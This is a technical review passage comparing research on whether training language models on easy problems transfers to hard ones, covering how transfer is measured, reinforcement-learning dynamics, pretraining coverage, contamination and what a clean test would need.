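Kordi and colleagues partly attribute their results to the human difficulty measures, because questions that are hard for people may not be hard for models. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell as difficulty rose on each of their measures. They also found strong transfer from easy to hard questions when they measured difficulty by the average loss of several 7-billion-parameter models.

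The size of the difficulty gap between training and test questions also matters, since both studies found weaker transfer over larger gaps. But for measures such as question length, Hase and colleagues compared the bottom 30% of questions with the top 30%. These groups are on average 70 percentile points apart, the same distance as seven steps between Kordi's bins. The gap was therefore wide unless these measures missed what makes questions hard for models.

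The two studies also measured transfer differently. Suppose a model answers 50% of hard problems correctly before training, 51.5% after training on easy problems and 52% after training on hard ones. By Hase's measure, easy data recovered 75% of the gap. By Kordi's measure, easy data gained 1.5 points, which looks like almost no transfer. Hase's measure shows whether easy data can replace hard data, while Kordi's shows whether easy data help at all. Kordi and colleagues did not report accuracy on the training bin, because the model had seen those questions. Their results therefore don't show whether easy data failed where hard data would have helped, or whether no data would have helped, as may well be the case for ARC.

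The starting models also differed. Hase and colleagues mainly used a model without instruction training, which needs examples to show it what kind of answer people want. On GSM8K, eight solved examples raised its accuracy from 5% to 56%, and much of that jump must come from abilities it already had. Kordi's models had already learned to follow instructions, so they had less to gain. They were also fine-tuned for five passes on a narrow set of questions, which can damage other abilities in a way that examples in a prompt can't. These differences in baseline and starting model probably explain much of the disagreement, but nobody has measured both quantities on the same models and questions.

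### Three other designs

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) and *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The table compares their designs with the one Ding's team used.

| Study | Training | Easy and hard problems | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
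| Sun and colleagues | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with a learned evaluator | Competition math, levels 1–3 and levels 4–5 | The model fine-tuned on easy problems only | Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems and from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones |
| Ding and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Seven levels, estimated from the results of people or models | The same model trained on problems of random difficulty | Gains where training and test difficulty were similar |
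| Pikus and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with correct final answers | Easiest and hardest 10%, by the model's own success rate | The model before training | On GSM8K, gains of 3 to 15 points from easy problems and 34 to 39 from hard ones |

Sun and colleagues reasoned that judging a solution is easier than writing one. They trained an evaluator on easy problems to predict whether each step of a solution is correct, then used it to score solutions to hard problems. This helped when the evaluator only had to choose among finished solutions. In a programming test, a 34-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on introductory problems solved 18 of 300 interview-level problems with one attempt at each. When an evaluator trained on the same introductory problems chose among 16 attempts at each problem, the model solved 32.

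The evidence from their reinforcement learning is weaker. Their percentages imply that the test contained 262 hard math problems, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% is three more problems solved. One algorithm reached 16.0% when trained only on easy problems, but 10.7% when also trained on hard problems, for which the evaluator was the only source of reward. The evaluator was scoring problems outside the range it was trained on, and the model may have learned to repeat the evaluator's mistakes.

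Pikus and colleagues tested their smallest model on a competition exam much harder than its training problems. The exam had 15 questions, and the model had eight attempts at each. It solved five questions before training, five after training on easy grade-school problems and six after training on hard ones. A difference of one question is too small to support their claim that training on hard problems generalises better. Their much larger gains on GSM8K are more convincing, but those test questions had the usual mix of difficulties.

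### Reinforcement learning on problems the model already solves

The training algorithm gives one reason why easy problems did so little for Pikus and colleagues. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and the algorithm reinforces those that did better than the group average. If all the solutions are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. With groups of eight and a chance $p$ of solving the problem, the chance of a mixed group is

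$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

The chance of a mixed group is 99% for $p = 0.5$, but only 8% for $p = 0.99$ or $p = 0.01$. In the GSM8K experiments with the smallest model, 34% of training steps on hard problems had mixed groups, compared with 4% on easy ones. Under divergence bounds, low error on easy problems is desirable, but here a model that already has zero error on them learns nothing more from $P$, whatever its error on $Q$.

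Newer work suggests that the best training problems are those the model solves some of the time. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers sorted math problems by how often a model solved them in eight attempts. Medium problems gave the largest gains, easy ones gave small but stable gains, and problems the model never solved helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together beat training on all the problems. Pikus and colleagues defined "hard" differently, which may explain why their results seem to contradict these. Their hard problems were the hardest tenth of a grade-school set, and many would count as medium in the newer study because the model sometimes solved them.

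The newer study also trained models on a single problem at a time, and none of these runs solved any test problem in the hardest group. With so little training data, this is weak evidence about easy data in general. A more worrying result came from a very hard geometry problem, where a model wrote the correct number without any reasoning and the algorithm reinforced that. The reward checked only the final answer, so even correct labels could teach the model to guess.

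*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning produced meaningful improvements only on easier groups of problems. Training on easy problems reduced the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts. Training only on hard problems steadily increased the share solved among those the original model could not solve, but the model gradually lost the ability to solve easy ones. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) describes a compromise, training on simpler rewrites of each hard problem. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% in earlier work. Because the rewrites come from the hard problems, they resemble $Q$ more closely than an ordinary set of easy problems does. The method still needs a way to check final answers, and the hardest problems may not have one.

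### Pretraining as hidden coverage

If a language model answers college physics questions better after seeing ten high-school questions with answers in its prompt, its knowledge of college physics must come almost entirely from pretraining. The answers to ten four-option questions carry at most 20 bits of information, enough to distinguish $4^{10}$ (about a million) possible rules, which is too little to teach a model college physics.

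The relevant training distribution is therefore much wider than the easy set, because it includes the pretraining text, which probably contains hard problems with their solutions. If one document in a million is a worked college physics problem, a collection of ten billion documents contains 10,000 of them. Even if the easy and hard sets have disjoint supports, $Q$ can still lie within the support of everything the model has trained on. In that case, the experiments test how well easy examples draw out an existing ability, and they are poor evidence about extrapolation.

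Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, and they do not claim to have taught it new skills. To check whether the examples conveyed only the format of the task, they also tried trivially simple questions in the same format on two of their datasets. Accuracy depended on which questions the prompt contained, so format alone did not explain the gains.

This reading may also explain why the gains in Kordi's results stayed close to the training bin. A model that already follows instructions may show most of what it knows before any fine-tuning. If so, further training on one bin would mainly adapt it to questions of that kind.

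Hidden coverage makes the problem easier but doesn't solve it. To determine the answers to hard problems, the easy labels only have to select among the behaviours that the model learned in pretraining, not among all possible rules. But pretraining text contains common mistakes as well as correct solutions. If the model has learned both the true rule $f$ and the supervisor's rule $g$, easy problems on which the two agree can't distinguish between them.

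Pretraining text also probably gives the best coverage of problems with known answers, where developers need it least. Those problems are the most likely to appear in the text with correct solutions, and they are the only ones on which researchers can measure accuracy. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for questions that no amount of human effort can reliably answer, such as unsolved scientific problems.

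### What memorised questions do to the numbers

Pretraining text sometimes contains the test questions, which is called contamination. Neither Hase's team nor Kordi's could rule it out, and Hase's team suspects that one of the models it used, Qwen-72B, was trained on its trivia questions with worked reasoning.

The effect depends on when the model can recall the answers. Suppose a model scores 30% on unseen hard questions without training, 32% after training on easy questions and 40% after training on hard ones. Now suppose the model has memorised 30% of the test questions.

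| Case | No training | Easy training | Hard training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memorised questions | 30.0% | 32.0% | 40.0% | 20% |
| All three versions recall the memorised answers | 51.0% | 52.4% | 58.0% | 20% |
| Only the trained versions recall them | 30.0% | 52.4% | 58.0% | 80% |

If all versions of the model recall the answers, the recovered share stays the same, but the gain from easy training shrinks from 2 points to 1.4. This contamination makes transfer look weaker in a study like Kordi's. If the model needs a few examples before it answers in the right form, the untrained version may fail on questions whose answers it has memorised. The recovered share then rises from 20% to 80%, although transfer to unseen questions is as poor as before.

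Contamination can also distort the difficulty scale. A question that many models have memorised looks easy in a table of their results, even if a model that had never seen it would usually get it wrong. Kordi's easiest bins may therefore contain some harder questions that models had memorised.

### What a clean test needs

Both teams recommend testing on private questions or questions written after the models' pretraining cutoff. This removes memorised answers but not hidden coverage, because a new college physics question still resembles thousands of old ones. To test extrapolation, researchers need to remove the whole class of hard problems from the pretraining data.

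In a chess experiment, Ding and colleagues used a small GPT-2 model that had trained on game records that did not overlap with the test puzzles. Its gains extended further from the training difficulty than those of GPT-3.5 Turbo on math problems. This is encouraging, but ordinary games also contain difficult positions, so the model may have already seen positions like those in the hard puzzles.

Synthetic tasks allow much tighter control. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) uses them to observe which reasoning strategies a model learns and which of these carry over to harder problems outside the training distribution. It attributes the difference to how much information each reasoning step contributes. Chen and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition, and a standard design failed on numbers just one digit longer than those in training. These models could not have seen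 harder problems in earlier training, and transfer was much worse than in the benchmark studies. But they were also small and trained only on addition, so the lack of exposure to harder problems is not the only possible cause.

A clean test would also need all three baselines on the same hard questions, with an untrained version that already answers in the right format. It would need more questions than most of these studies had. Detecting a three-point difference between two accuracies near 50% with 95% confidence takes roughly 2,200 questions if the two sets of errors are independent. Hase and colleagues had between 333 and 1,588 hard questions per set, and Sun and colleagues had 262.
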